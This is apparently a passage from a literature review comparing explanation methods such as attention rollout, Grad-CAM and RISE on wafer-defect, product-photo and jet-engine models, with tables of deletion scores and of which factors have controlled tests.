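*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tests a possible reason for these reversals. Its native-readout hypothesis is that an explanation is more faithful when it uses the same operations as the model's decision. Rollout is close to a vision transformer's mechanism because it is computed from the attention matrices. Grad-CAM suits networks that keep a spatial map until the end, as convolutional networks and Swin do.

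One study trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers and later repeated the test with photographs of manufactured objects. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for one training run.

| Network and method | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | Photographs, pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
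| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Rollout ranked first by a wide margin on the wafer images when the test set pixels to zero, but third when the test blurred them, with the same networks and maps. Zero is the background value in these images, so setting pixels to zero erases a defect, while blurring can leave part of a compact defect visible. Rollout ranked last on the photographs, even though its maps overlapped most with the defects that annotators had marked (0.24, against 0.10 to 0.14 for the others).

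In the first column, both the network and the method vary, so Jia and colleagues also tried other methods on the wafer ViT. Over three training runs, rollout averaged 0.211 and last-layer attention 0.367. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random order (0.480), which seems to support the hypothesis.

Jia and colleagues show only one Grad-CAM map of the wafer ViT, and it is blank. Nishankar and colleagues point out that a ViT classifier uses only the classification token after the last layer, so the patches there receive no gradient. They therefore took Grad-CAM's values from an earlier point. Grad-CAM may have failed on the wafer ViT because of where Jia and colleagues applied it.

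RISE's results are more direct evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis. RISE treats the network as a black box, yet it scored between 0.09 and 0.13 on all four wafer networks, better than any method that uses the network's internals. Jia and colleagues accept this and present closeness as a guide to compatibility that doesn't guarantee the closest method is best. On the photographs, RISE did better than rollout on one network but worse than Grad-CAM on the other three.

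Rollout's maps are not always flat. On the wafer maps, rollout on ViT-Tiny produced a few bright spots that moved with the defect. ViT-Tiny and ViT-B/16 both have 12 layers, so depth alone cannot explain the flat maps on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 highlighted almost the same corner of every wafer, which made it closer than rollout to the imaginary method that always returns the same map. Its average stability was still 0.83, close to rollout's 0.85.

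### A time but not a sensor

The choice of tokens can limit what an attention map shows. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how many more cycles a jet engine would run before failure, using a table of sensor readings from 30 cycles. Their Transformer treats each cycle as one token that combines all the sensors, so its attention weights can distinguish cycles but not individual sensors. To draw a full map, Nguyen and colleagues copied each cycle's weight to every sensor.

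They then set each method's top 20% of the table's cells to zero. This changed the predicted remaining life by 35.8 cycles with integrated gradients, 35.3 with erasure and 12.6 with attention. The comparison is unfair to attention, partly because the attention scores came from the Transformer and the other scores came from a recurrent network. Attention also scores only whole cycles, so its top 20% was about six complete cycles, whereas the other methods' top cells could cover one informative sensor through the whole window. A fairer test would run every method on the Transformer and add up the other methods' scores across sensors, so that every ranking was of whole cycles.

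The stability of a ranking again did not indicate its faithfulness. Adding slight noise to the readings left all three rankings almost unchanged, with correlations of about 0.98. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the recurrent network from a different starting point, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for erasure.

The task affected the results even when the architecture stayed the same. Integrated gradients and erasure were almost equal for engines that ran under one set of operating conditions. For engines that ran under six sets, erasure led integrated gradients by 61 cycles to 42 on one dataset and by 52 to 35 on another.

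### Which factors have a controlled test

Attention sinks can hide the effect of a change in task. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found heads that attended more to nouns, objects or negation after fine-tuning on certain tasks, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the classification and separator tokens. In an example from *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020), the separator received large attention weights but small attribution scores. Neither study removed the sinks to test whether the ranking of methods changed. Ferrando and Costa-jussà ran a test closer to this when they masked the final tokens of a translation network and measured word alignment again.

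The results on depth are also mixed. Rollout beat last-layer attention on both of Jia and colleagues' datasets, but raw attention beat rollout on all of Mehri and colleagues' transformers.

| Factor | Direction | Study | Controlled test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | More layers lead to more scores with the wrong sign; combining layers helps in some networks and hurts in others | Liu and colleagues' faithfulness violation test; Jia and colleagues; Mehri and colleagues | Partly: Liu and colleagues added layers, but no study explains when rollout helps |
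| Sinks | Lower the rank of raw attention relative to scores that discount them | Ferrando and Costa-jussà's masking of the final tokens | For word alignment only |
| Number of sequences | A second text makes attention more necessary for accuracy | Vashishth and colleagues | No: the datasets and the second text's route to the answer also change |
| Class dependence | Several classes in one image favour class-specific scores over rollout | *What Helps—and What Hurts* | No: the image sets and methods differ in other ways |
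| Metric | Stability favours rollout, while the faithfulness estimate puts it last | Nishankar and colleagues | Yes: same network and images |
| Baseline | Setting pixels to zero favours rollout, and blurring favours Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 | Jia and colleagues | Yes: same networks and maps |
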